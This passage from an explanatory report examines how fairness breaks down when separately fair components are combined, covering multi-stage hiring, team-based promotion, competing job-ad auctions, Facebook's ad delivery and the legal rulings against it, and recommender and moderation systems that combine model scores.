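Emelianov and colleagues define the price of local fairness as the best precision under global fairness divided by the best precision under local fairness. In this example, the price is 1.14. The highest price they found was 1.6, which they describe as a 60% reduction in precision. The globally fair selection was 60% more precise than the locally fair one, so the reduction is 37.5%. At that price, a firm that could have made 80 good hires out of 100 under global fairness makes 50 under local fairness.

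They also asked whether it is better to reveal a person's sex, or another sensitive attribute, early or late. When the selection rule could use the attribute from the first stage, a locally fair rule usually selected candidates almost as well as a globally fair one. The gap was larger when the attribute appeared only at the second stage, probably because the locally fair rule had to be cautious at first while the globally fair rule could correct imbalances later. But hiding the attribute at the first stage also made the best globally fair selection closer to fair at that stage. A firm that removes names and gender from CVs may therefore get much of the benefit of local fairness without imposing it. In a few cases neither approach worked well, and requiring even approximate fairness at each stage made the selection much worse.

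The figure of 1.6 shows what can happen, but it is a poor guide to what a typical employer should expect. The experiments used three public datasets, on income, reoffending and credit, and artificially split six yes-or-no features into two stages. The calculation also assumes that the firm knows exactly how likely each kind of candidate is to succeed.

Jia, Hanasusanto and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data*, criticise that assumption because firms only see how the people they hired turned out. Their method gives extra weight to successful candidates who resemble those the old process usually rejected. On adapted public datasets, it improved precision by 11.6% and reduced unfairness by 38% compared with the existing selection policy. However, it requires that every kind of candidate had some chance of passing every stage,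 so a firm that has never interviewed anyone with a bad résumé would have no such candidates to give extra weight to.

### When promotion depends on the team

When a manager promotes the best person on a team, each member's chance of promotion depends on who else is on it. Dwork and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, call this kind of process a cohort pipeline. They require the firm to choose the team in an individually fair way and then to treat similar people within it similarly, but these requirements don't limit how unfair the whole process can be.

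Four people apply for two places on a team. Ana, Ben and Cara each have a qualification score of 0.9, and Dev has 0.3. Under the fairness rule, two people's chances may differ by no more than the difference in their scores. Ana, Ben and Cara must therefore have equal chances, while Dev's may differ from theirs by up to 60 percentage points. The firm tosses a coin and hires either Ana and Ben or Cara and Dev. A year later, the manager promotes one member of the team. If the team is Ana and Ben, each has a 50% chance. If it is Cara and Dev, the manager uses the full 60 points, giving Cara an 80% chance and Dev 20%.

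| | Score | Chance of job | Chance of promotion once hired | Chance of job and promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Ben | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Cara | 0.9 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Dev | 0.3 | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Ana and Cara are equally qualified, but Cara is much more likely to be promoted, even though neither stage is unfair on its own. Even if all four applicants were identical, a firm could promote everyone on one team and nobody on the other and still treat teammates equally.

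An audit of hiring would find that all four have the same chance of a job. An audit of promotions would compare Ana with Ben, or Cara with Dev, and also find no problem. Neither audit compares Ana with Cara, because they never work together. The firm hires only one of the two teams, so its promotion records don't show how the other pair would have done. To find the unfairness, an auditor has to know which teams the firm could have formed, how likely each was, and how the manager would have treated its members.

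This can happen to a firm that means well. Dwork and colleagues describe one that places its talented minority recruits on the same team so that they can support each other. If each team has a fixed bonus pot, those recruits compete with each other for bonuses. In one of their examples, two people who score 0.8 on a strong team each get 35% of their team's pot, while someone with the same score on a weaker team gets 57% of that team's pot. A person who scores 0.6 on the weaker team also gets more than a person who scores 0.7 on the strong one.

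Spreading the talented recruits out solves this problem but creates another if the firm pays every member of a team the same bonus, based on the team's average ability. The person with an ability of 0.8 on the weaker team then gets 40, and the two on the stronger team get 60 each. Whether a hiring practice is fair therefore depends on a pay policy that someone else may write later.

Matching the teams' average quality isn't enough either. A malicious firm could pair each minority recruit with a slightly better majority colleague, so that the minority recruit is rarely the best on the team.

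### Before and after the job offer

How unfair the firm looks depends on which of the table's last two columns you use. Ana's and Cara's chances of getting both a job and a promotion, which Dwork and colleagues call the unconditional outcome, differ by 15 percentage points. Their chances of promotion once hired, the conditional outcome, differ by 30 points.

The unconditional gap shrinks as jobs become scarcer. Suppose two applicants each have a 10% chance of being hired and, once hired, one is certain to be promoted and the other has no chance. Their unconditional chances of promotion differ by only 10 percentage points, which would be acceptable for two people at a distance of 0.1. But if the firm printed the chance of promotion on its job offers, one offer would show 100% and the other 0%, and the second person would rightly think their offer much worse.

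Dwork and colleagues suggest using the conditional comparison when the later decision comes long after hiring, as with bonuses and promotions. The unconditional one may fit better when only the final result matters, for example when interviews immediately follow a résumé screen.

Averages can also hide a difference. Suppose two recruits are equally qualified. The first always gets an offer with a 70% chance of promotion. The second gets an offer with certain promotion 70% of the time and an offer with no chance of promotion the other 30%. Their average prospects are the same, but only the second recruit knows from the offer whether promotion will follow. To capture this, Dwork and colleagues compare the whole range of possible outcomes. Their measure ignores small shifts in the chance of promotion, so a recruit who always gets 0.70 counts as close to one who gets 0.69 or 0.71. By that measure,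 the two recruits above are 0.6 apart.

### Hiring before the promotion rule exists

A firm often hires people years before it decides how to promote or pay them, so it can't check the whole process at once. Dwork and colleagues propose that it commit in advance to a family of permitted promotion and pay rules, defined by a limit on how differently a rule may treat two people on different teams. The firm then hires in a way that is fair under every rule in the family. Roughly, similar people must have similar chances of being hired and of joining each kind of team.

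If the permitted promotion rules ignore teammates, any fair hiring method keeps the whole process fair. A broader family of rules lets teammates matter, but when one person replaces another on a team, their chances of promotion can differ by at most the distance between them. The distance between Ana and Cara is zero, so Cara must have the same chance alongside Dev as Ana would. The manager's promotion rule satisfies this condition, so the problem lies in the coin toss, which always pairs Ana with Ben and Cara with Dev.

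The firm can fix this by drawing two of the four names at random, which makes all six pairs equally likely. If Ana is hired, she is equally likely to work with Ben, Cara or Dev, so her chance of promotion is the average of 50%, 50% and 80%, which is 60%. Ben and Cara now have 60% too, and Dev still has 20%. The promotion rule is unchanged, and each person still has a 50% chance of a job.

A plain lottery gives Dev the same chance of a job as Ana, which few employers would accept. Dwork and colleagues offer a method that can favour stronger candidates. The firm tosses a weighted coin for each applicant, with similar weights for similar people. If enough applicants win their toss, the firm picks the team at random from them. Otherwise it starts again. Under mild conditions, this method also protects the conditional outcomes.

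Some teams need a particular mix of people, which random swaps would destroy. For these teams, the firm can limit itself to rules that depend only on how many people of each quality level are on the team. It can then decide the mix first and choose fairly within each level, provided it draws from the levels in roughly similar proportions.

*Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose the best team without widening any gap between candidates. In one example, a firm wants two of four people with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The chances of selection must add up to 2, but the scores add up to 1.9, so the firm adds 0.025 to each score and uses the results, 0.125, 0.325, 0.625 and 0.925, as the chances. The team's expected total score is about 1.32, compared with 0.95 for a lottery. But the guarantee covers only each person's chance of selection,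 not who their teammates are, so on its own it would not have protected Ana.

The robust methods have limits. Some families of rules are so broad that no hiring method is fair under all of them. The firm also has to choose its rule without regard to who is on the team, so it can't switch to equal bonuses to avoid giving the largest one to someone it dislikes. And the theory uses a single measure of similarity throughout, although the best engineer on a team may not make the best manager, which is the résumé problem at a later stage.

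### Balanced shortlists

Many firms try to correct an imbalance at the shortlist without constraining the final decision, partly because US law prohibits hiring quotas. The best-known example, the National Football League's Rooney Rule, requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) found that a stronger policy, a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women, does not necessarily produce equal hires even if the manager has no bias.

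When fewer women than men apply, the screening algorithm has to go further down its ranking of women to fill half the shortlist. If the manager judges candidates the way the algorithm does, she will find the shortlisted women weaker on average and hire fewer of them. If her judgments are unrelated to the algorithm's, she will hire men and women equally. A balanced shortlist is therefore less effective the more closely the manager agrees with the algorithm.

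Parasurama and Ipeirotis tested this with records of about 800,000 applications to eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict which applicants passed the first screen and another to predict whom the hiring managers chose. They then simulated the policy for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. In the simulation, women made up 31% of applicants on average, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists after the first interview. In engineering and technical jobs, they made up 36% of finalists. The model of the managers' choices was only moderately accurate.

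The averages imply that the algorithm passed women at about 2.2 times men's rate, and that the managers then passed women at about 0.7 times men's rate. The managers' step would fail the four-fifths rule, even though the simulated managers applied the same cut-off to everyone. An auditor who looked only at that step could easily blame the managers for a gap that the shortlist created.

The proposed remedy is an algorithm that disagrees with the manager more, shortlisting people she would probably overlook but who are still competitive by her standards. This can also improve the quality of hires, because two different judgments of equal accuracy contain more information than two similar ones. Firms often do the opposite and train their screening tools to imitate past human decisions.

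A first stage that is biased against a group can make it harder for an auditor to notice bias at the second. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models a screener who underrates one of two equally able groups. Members of that group must be better to pass, so those who pass are stronger on average. In one calculation, their average chance of success was 34%, compared with 18% for the favoured group. A fair second stage should then pass them at a higher rate, so equal pass rates there may indicate a second bias.

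Adding interviewers doesn't help much if they share the same bias. By Arbuzov's calculation, a panel of twelve whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent interviewers. The people a firm hires and promotes may sit on its next hiring panel. In a simulated team that chooses its own replacements, a seven-to-five majority that arises by chance can persist if members prefer their own type. Giving both groups equal seats on the panel removes the majority's advantage. Apart from a comparison with data on peer review, these results come from the model, not from measurements of real firms.

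All these models assume that candidates go through the same well-defined stages, which real firms don't always manage. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) lists fifteen ways one organisation's hiring process could become unfair. For instance, some candidates might learn the screening questions in advance, and managers might favour one internal candidate over another without a comparable evaluation. Nobody was explicitly responsible for checking that staff carried out the fairness-related steps consistently. Two analysts examined the process independently, and only seven of the fifteen hazards appeared on both lists.

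## Job advertisements that compete for one slot

Suppose an employer's job advertisement reaches 1,000 qualified men and 400 qualified women, and one in ten of each applies. If the employer then treats its 100 male and 40 female applicants identically at every stage, its selection-rate ratio is 1.00. The ratio counts only people who applied, so it leaves out the advertisement's unequal reach, which arose on a website the employer doesn't run. Dwork and Ilvento use online advertising to show that reach can be unequal even when every advertiser bids fairly.

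### Two fair bidders

A household-goods company and an employer compete for the only advertising space on a web page. Two visitors, Ella and Farah, are equally qualified for the employer's job. The employer bids on each of them with probability 0.5, since individual fairness requires equal chances for equally qualified people. The household-goods company bids on Ella with probability 0.8 and on Farah with probability 0.2, because Ella buys far more household goods. This is also fair if the distance between the two women, measured by how they differ as shoppers, is at least 0.6. When both companies bid, the household-goods company pays more and wins the space.

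The job advertisement therefore appears only if the employer bids and the other company doesn't:

Ella: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.10

Farah: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40

Farah is four times as likely as Ella to see the job ad. Dwork and Ilvento require a system to be fair for each task separately, so a difference in shopping habits can't justify a difference in access to jobs. Ella and Farah are at a distance of zero as job candidates, so their chances of seeing the ad should be equal, but they differ by 0.30.

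This example contains most of the proof for the case where one advertiser always wins. If the employer bids on both people with probability q, and the household-goods company bids on them with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the gap between their chances of seeing the job advertisement is q × (p₁ − p₂). The gap is zero only if the employer never bids or the household-goods company bids on both people with the same probability. Unfair gaps can also arise between people who aren't equally qualified. If the employer's bidding probabilities for Ella and Farah may differ by up to 0.1, and the employer bids on them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, the advertisement reaches them with probabilities 0.08 and 0.40.

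A different way of settling ties doesn't solve the problem. If a coin toss decides whenever both companies bid, Ella sees the job advertisement with probability 0.30 and Farah with probability 0.45, so the gap halves but remains. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks and any tie-breaking rule, there are bidders who are individually fair alone and unfair together. (The theorem excludes distance measures under which any two people are either identical or completely different.)

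In the general proof, one advertiser must sometimes lose when both bid, whatever rule picks the winner. Suppose that advertiser already treats two people as differently as its distance measure allows, and the rival bids far more often on the person with the lower chance of seeing that advertiser's ad. This person then loses more views of the ad than the other does, which pushes the gap between their chances past the limit. The rival can always do this while bidding fairly, because individual fairness limits the difference between two chances, not their ratio. Chances of 0.04 and 0.001 differ by only 0.039, but the first is forty times the second.

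The theorem shows that unfair combinations exist, not that they are common. To estimate how common they might be, Dwork and Ilvento simulated groups of 100 students who could each be invited to a free pizza lunch or a seminar held at the same time, but not both. When the seminar had priority, 23% of pairs of students differed in their chances of a pizza invitation by more than the fairness rule allowed. When a coin toss decided between the two invitations, the figures were about 20% of pairs for pizza and 14% for the seminar, although the worst violations were roughly half as large. Deciding by how much each student wanted pizza raised the pizza figure to 42%. This is a toy example, but the students' interest in pizza was unrelated to their interest in the seminar, so the unfairness didn't depend on a contrived link between the two.

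An employer could also exploit the effect. Suppose it wants mostly men for a technical job, and women's résumés mention teamwork more often than men's. It could advertise a single management post aggressively to people with teamwork skills, so that many women see that advertisement instead of the technical one.

### Drawing the advertiser first

In Dwork and Ilvento's remedy, the platform chooses an advertiser at random before anyone bids, with the same odds for every visitor. Only the chosen advertiser then decides whether to show its advertisement. If it declines, the space stays empty, even if the other advertiser wanted it. When the employer's chance of being chosen is w, its advertisement reaches each person with w times the probability it would have had alone. Differences between people's chances of seeing the advertisement shrink by the same factor, so an employer whose bidding was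 fair alone remains fair.

The table gives the expected results when Ella and Farah each view the page once.

| Rule | Ella sees job ad | Farah sees job ad | Household-goods ads shown | Empty spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household goods wins ties | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss on ties | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Advertiser drawn first, even odds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Employer compensates | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

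Drawing first cuts the number of advertisements shown from 1.5 to 1.0. The household-goods company bears the entire loss in this example, but might not with other numbers. In the pizza simulation, each event lost about half the value it would have had without a competitor, and raising everyone's chance of an invitation by 10% reduced the loss to about 40%. A platform that earns money from each advertisement has little reason to adopt the method voluntarily.

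The last row shows a second remedy, which keeps the household-goods company's priority. Ella's space is free 20% of the time and Farah's is free 80% of the time, so the employer ignores three quarters of the occasions when Farah's is free. Both women then see the advertisement with probability 0.10. Farah sees it less often than before, and Ella sees it no more often. The employer could raise both probabilities to 0.20 by bidding on every occasion it doesn't ignore, but no higher, because Ella's space is free only 20% of the time.

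The second remedy would also make the employer look discriminatory to an auditor who tested its bidding alone, because it bids four times as often on Ella as on Farah, although they are equally qualified. And the employer has to know how often its rivals take each person's ad space. If the rivals change their bids, the correction can itself become unfair.

### Accepted somewhere

A job seeker needs to see a vacancy only once, just as a student needs only one college place. Suppose one student has a 0.1 chance of admission at each of ten colleges and another has no chance at any of them. Their chances differ by only 0.1 at each college, but if the colleges decide independently, their chances of getting at least one place differ by 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

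More applications don't always widen the gap. For students with chances of 0.5 and 0.1, the gap starts at 0.40, peaks at about 0.60 after three applications and falls back below 0.40 after nine. Dwork and Ilvento found that adding a college to a group that is already fair overall is safe if everyone has at least an even chance of getting in somewhere in the group and at least an even chance at the new college. Several selective colleges can count as one if everyone has at least an even chance of getting into one of them.

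Repetition should also help Ella, although the gap between her and Farah is wider after five page views than after one. After five views, Ella has a 41% chance of having seen the job advertisement at least once, compared with 92% for Farah. After twenty views, the chances are 88% and almost 100%. Dwork and Ilvento therefore worry less about advertisements that run many times, as long as nobody is systematically excluded. More views don't help a person if a rival outbids the employer for them every time.

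An accepted student may also be unable to attend without financial aid. In another of their examples, a university admits ten students with the same academic record, two of whom can pay their own way. The financial aid office has a limited budget and gives each of the ten the same chance of a full package. The two who can pay will attend with or without it, while the three who need full support can attend only if they get it. Admissions and aid each treat the students equally by their own standards, but the students' chances of attending differ.

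### The mothers nobody counted

Comparing men and women would reveal the problem if household-goods companies outbid employers for women in general, but the employer's attempt to correct it can go wrong. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, 40 of the women are new mothers, and a household-goods company always outbids the employer for the new mothers.

| Who sees the job ad | Men | All women | New mothers | Other women |
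|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer bids equally | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0 of 40 | 30 of 60 |
| Employer bids more on women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 of 40 | 50 of 60 |

The employer notices the ratio of 0.60 and raises its bids on women until the ratio reaches 1.00. All the extra views go to women without new babies, because those are the only women whose ad slots it can win. An automated bidding system that equalises the ratio between the sexes could produce this result without anyone intending it. Individual fairness would rule this out, since it compares each mother with equally qualified people. Methods that check many subgroups could also detect it, but only if the data identify parents, and employers may not be allowed to collect that information.

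Sometimes the standard group check can't detect the harm. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a hospital that advertises cancer screening to older adults and checks that the advertisement reaches all races equally. A grocery delivery service that targets women competes for the same slot. If the service wins the slot, women over 50 miss the screening advertisement, but the hospital's check still shows equal rates across races because the service reaches women of every race equally.

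### What Facebook showed to whom

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had found that an advertisement for science and technology careers reached mostly men, even though women who saw it were more likely to click than men. They suspected that showing advertisements to women cost more, so the advertisement lost more of the auctions for women. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested that explanation on Facebook by running the same advertisement for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and under 45% at high budgets. A neutral advertiser with a small budget therefore reached proportionally fewer women, as Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation would predict.

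Facebook's estimates of relevance also skewed who saw the advertisements, apparently more than competition did. The auction takes into account how relevant an advertisement is likely to be to each user, so a lower bid can win. To isolate that step, Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, to the same target audience and with the same budget, using five different pictures for each. All the advertisements faced the same competitors, but the audience that saw those for lumber jobs was over 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and for taxi jobs it was 75% Black. These differences are far larger than the shift of about ten percentage points in the budget test, although the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

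The skew came not from users' reactions to these particular advertisements but evidently from Facebook's software, which predicted who would be interested from the picture itself. The researchers made some pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Across the United States, the hidden pictures chosen to appeal to men reached an audience about 58% male, compared with 44% for those chosen to appeal to women. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding and a cosmetics advertisement after six and a half hours. The proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

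*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) tests whether differences in qualifications explain why some job advertisements reach more men or more women. It compares advertisements for driving jobs at Domino's and Instacart, which have similar requirements but employ different proportions of men and women. Facebook delivered the two advertisements to significantly different mixes of men and women, and LinkedIn didn't. Qualifications can't explain Facebook's result. Different interests might, but a person who is less likely to click on a vacancy may still be well suited to the job. LinkedIn's result also suggests that a large platform can deliver such advertisements without the skew.

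All this evidence comes from advertisements that researchers bought themselves, and Ali and colleagues say they can't tell how job advertisements are delivered in general. But none of their job advertisements targeted either sex, so the experiments do show that an advertisement can reach a skewed audience even when the employer's choices are neutral.

### Rules for targeting and rules for delivery

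The first reforms dealt with the advertiser's step. In 2019 Facebook settled lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or certain kinds of location. It introduced the limits in the United States and later in Canada and the European Union, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026). These limits could not have prevented the skew that Ali and colleagues found.

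In June 2022 the US government reached a settlement with Meta, Facebook's owner, that covered ad delivery, but only for housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the housing law. According to the Justice Department, Meta also stopped using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing advertisements and built a Variance Reduction System to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees them. The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the department accepted, reviews compliance. Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026 under a later agreement on the Justice Department's targets for the system.

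*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real advertisements and found that it reduces disparities. But the system also raises the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reaches fewer people. Random drawing has a similar cost, but the platform pays it instead of the advertiser. The evaluation also describes an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's version.

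According to the evaluation, the settlement's terms are also flawed. Meta may apply the system only to small advertisers, and it may meet its targets by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, as the employer did to Farah. The targets also count views instead of people. If 100 men see a housing advertisement once each and 20 women see it five times each, both groups have 100 views, but five times as many men have heard about the home.

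The campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral wording and pictures. Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann told Anadolu Ajansı that Facebook showed ads for electricians and mechanics mainly to men, and ads for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women. Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results, and the campaigners complained to regulators in both countries.

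On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had committed indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. According to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the institute thought that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. This puts the duty on the company that runs the combined system, which makes sense because no single advertiser can see who else is bidding or how Facebook predicts relevance. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

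France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion about sex discrimination on 10 October 2025, and Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The watchdog recommended changes and gave Meta three months to report what it had done. In the longer version of the story on LexisNexis, a Meta spokesperson said the company was "assessing our options".

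The Dutch institute did not find discrimination by age, although the campaigners' tests had also shown differences between age groups. Bannor suspects that ethnic origin also affects who sees which jobs, but the tests can't confirm this because their results show only the audience's sex and age.

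## Recommenders and moderation systems that combine scores

Websites that recommend books, videos or posts usually run several models, often built by separate teams. One model might predict whether a visitor will click on an item, and another how highly she will rate it if she does. The site combines the predictions into one score, often by multiplying them, and ranks the items by it. Models that are fair individually can be unfair when combined, as with the competing advertisers in Dwork and Ilvento's theorem. In a test on a commercial recommender, however, correcting each model separately removed most of the unfairness.

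### Four books

In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021) imagine a site with two books by non-white authors and two by white authors.

| Book | Author | Click prediction | Rating prediction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| B | Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| C | White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| D | White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The click model ranks the books B, D, C, A, and the rating model ranks them A, C, D, B. Each ranking has one non-white author in the top half and one in the bottom half. Ranking the books by the product of the two scores puts both white authors in the top half.

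The two predictions for every book add up to 0.5, and when a sum is fixed, the product is larger the closer the two numbers are. Multiplying therefore favours books that do fairly well on both models over books that do very well on one and badly on the other. In this example, the white authors wrote the books that do fairly well on both. An audit of one model can't detect this effect, because it depends on how the click and rating predictions are paired. In a general version of the example, one group still takes all the top places even when the scores are arbitrarily close together.

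Each single-model ranking gives the two groups equal exposure only if first and second place are worth the same. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues measure exposure as rank^−0.65, which falls with each place. The exposure gap is the difference between the two groups' total exposure, divided by their sum. By this measure, each model alone favours non-white authors by 0.11, but the product of the two models' scores favours white authors by 0.29.

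### When medians add

Wang and colleagues also proved that fairness carries over under certain conditions. Their result uses the logarithms of the scores, which add when the scores are multiplied: log(f₀ × f₁) = log f₀ + log f₁. If the two groups have the same median log-score for each model, they also have the same median combined score, provided that certain distributions are symmetric around their centres. Within each group, these are the distributions of each model's log-scores and of the sums of the two log-scores.

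The proof relies on the fact that the median and the mean of a symmetric distribution are equal. For either group:

median of the sums = mean of the sums (the sums are symmetric)

= mean for model 0 + mean for model 1 (means always add)

= median for model 0 + median for model 1 (each model's log-scores are symmetric)

The last line is the same for both groups by assumption, so the first line must be too.

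Without symmetry, medians don't generally add. For example, suppose there are two groups of three books, and the first model gives the books in each group log-scores of 1, 2 and 3. If the second model gives the books in one group the same scores in the same order, their totals are 2, 4 and 6, with a median of 4. If it gives the books in the other group 2, 1 and 3, their totals are 3, 3 and 6, with a median of 3. Each model gives both groups the same set of scores, but the combined medians differ. The second group's totals aren't symmetric, which is why the theorem needs a condition on the sums.

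The four books violate a different condition, that the two groups have equal median log-scores. On each model, the medians correspond to a score of 0.20 for the non-white authors and about 0.245 for the white authors. The log-scores do meet the symmetry condition, since two numbers are always symmetric around their midpoint.

To test for symmetry, an auditor takes one group's log-scores from one model, finds their centre θ, and reflects each score x to 2θ − x. If the distribution is symmetric, the reflected scores should look like the originals. The auditor can compare them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With two groups and two models, the auditor needs six checks, four on the individual models' scores and two on the summed scores. Passing them doesn't prove symmetry, because the test can miss a lopsided distribution when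 the sample is small.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee each group a proportional share of the first page, which is all that most visitors look at. Equal medians mean only that half of each group's items land in the top half of the ranking. If one group's combined scores are more spread out, its items can fill most of the top places and most of the bottom ones.

This seems to have happened in one of the paper's simulations. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 items per group and adjusted both models so that their scores had the same distribution in both groups. When the two models' scores were independent, the exposure gap shrank from 0.53 to about 0.04 and reversed direction. When one group's scores were negatively correlated, so that items scoring high on one model tended to score low on the other, the gap fell only from 0.54 to 0.25. The likely cause is that high and low scores partly cancelled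 out, which made that group's combined scores about a third less spread out and left the top places to the other group. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the remaining gap to a loss of symmetry, but the simulated scores were normally distributed, so their combination should remain roughly symmetric.

### Repairing a model on paper

Engineers who already run a system don't have to rely on a theorem. They can estimate how fair the whole would be if one model were fair, using scores they have already logged. Wang and colleagues call this counterfactual testing:

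1. Sort each group's items by one model's score.
2. Give each item in one group the score of the item at the same position in the other group, so that both groups have the same distribution.
3. Multiply the adjusted scores by the other models' unchanged scores, rank the items again, and measure the gap.

A team can test every model and every combination of models with little computation because it doesn't have to retrain any of them. It may find that repairing one model makes the system worse, because that model's bias had been offsetting an opposite bias in another model.

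One experiment ranked people in a public dataset of German credit applicants by a made-up score that combined four attributes: amount of credit, age, number of existing credits and number of dependants. The exposure gap between men and women started at 0.22. No single repair brought it below 0.17, but repairing all four attributes reduced it to 0.07.

The more important test used a large production recommender with three models, one predicting clicks and two predicting different signs of satisfaction. The measure was pairwise accuracy, which is similar to equal opportunity. For pairs of items, one from each group, where the user responded well to only one, it is how often the system ranks that item higher. Pairwise accuracy was 74% when the item the user responded well to came from the favoured group and 59% when it came from the other, a gap of 0.155.

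Wang and colleagues first simulated the repairs and then retrained the models, adding a penalty to each one's training for treating the groups differently.

| Model repaired | Gap after simulated repair | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.121 | 0.067 |
| All three, separately | 0.022 | 0.013 |

No single repair was enough, but repairing all three separately almost closed the gap. This is strong evidence that worst-case failures need not be typical. Where different teams own a company's models, the result supports having each team repair its own model before anyone tries to redesign the whole system.

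It doesn't support skipping the final measurement. The simulated repair in the table brought each model's own gap to exactly zero, and the system still had a gap of 0.022. The team knew that the remainder was small only because it measured the complete ranking. The simulation was also a poor guide to which model to repair first. It pointed to the first satisfaction model, which turned out to be the least useful one to retrain alone. (The data had changed slightly in between, and the published figures have no error margins.)

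The result comes from one system, and Wang and colleagues name neither the product nor the groups. They suggest that fairness carried over because the models' scores were correlated. This is plausible, because if two models rank a pair of items in the same order, multiplying their scores keeps that order. Fairness would be less likely to carry over in a recommender whose models measure very different things. The paper's theorem for pairwise accuracy doesn't help much here, because it requires the combined accuracy to equal the sum of the two models' accuracies, which is impossible if each model is right more than half the time.

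### Hiding a comment if any classifier objects

Moderation systems often hide a comment if any one of several classifiers flags it. Suppose three classifiers each wrongly flag 2% of the harmless comments from each of two groups. In the first group, all three wrongly flag the same comments, so the system hides 2% of that group's harmless comments. In the second group, no two classifiers wrongly flag the same comment, so the system hides 6%. The system's error rate is three times as high for the second group, even though each classifier has the same error rate for both.

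Atwood, Tian and colleagues, also at Google, proved in *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (2023) that fairness carries over to the combined system if no two classifiers ever flag the same comment, because their error rates then add. They call this assumption very restrictive, since a comment can easily be both toxic and insulting. Their result also requires the auditor to test every classifier on comments that break none of the rules, not just on comments that don't break that classifier's own rule. The same problem came up in hiring, where "qualified" had to mean qualified for the final job at every stage.

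Their experiments didn't satisfy the assumption, but repairing the classifiers separately still worked. On a public dataset of online comments, they trained classifiers for identity attacks, insults and toxicity and checked the results for four groups. At the same level of fairness, the separately repaired classifiers performed better than a single classifier trained to predict the overall decision.

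They also tested a real filter that enforces a product policy. For two minority groups, the repair cut the ratio of the group's false-positive rate to the baseline rate by 35% and 17%, but it also lowered classifier performance by about 4%. They didn't publish the original ratios. If the first group had started at three times the baseline rate, it would still be at nearly twice the baseline after the repair.

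### Before and after the scoring models

A recommender retrieves candidates, scores them, and decides how much weight to give each score. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024), a NeurIPS workshop paper, points out that most audits look only at the scoring models. Gaps can also come from the retrieval step or the weights.

For example, a job site might separately predict how much each user will like a vacancy's pay and its hours, then give pay 80% of the weight for everyone. Even if both predictions are equally accurate for parents and non-parents, the site will serve parents worse if they care more about hours, and improving either model would not fix this.

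Hsu and colleagues therefore measure how useful the final recommendations are to each group of users and tune the whole system at once. They use Bayesian optimisation, which tries a combination of settings, measures the result and uses it to choose what to try next. This needs no theory of how the parts interact, but only the system's owner can do it. It also considers only the people who receive recommendations, so a bookshop could serve all its readers equally well and still rarely recommend books by non-white authors.

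Outsiders have much less to work with, even when a company publishes its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the social network X ranks posts in its main feed. A model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and replies. The system takes a weighted sum of these probabilities and multiplies it by a series of factors. With the default settings, the score of a reply from someone the viewer doesn't follow is multiplied by 0.75 twice, which leaves 56% of it. Neither factor looks drastic alone, but a new user who mostly reaches strangers through replies would face both.

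X has not released the model or the settings it uses, and the 30 weights in the public code are all zero by default. Outsiders can read the formula but can't run a counterfactual test, which requires the scores of real posts. The model also uses whether the author has a verification badge, which X sells, but outsiders can't tell from the code whether a badge raises a post's score. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 such gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to request non-public data, which could fill some of them.

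### One moderation system, three tests

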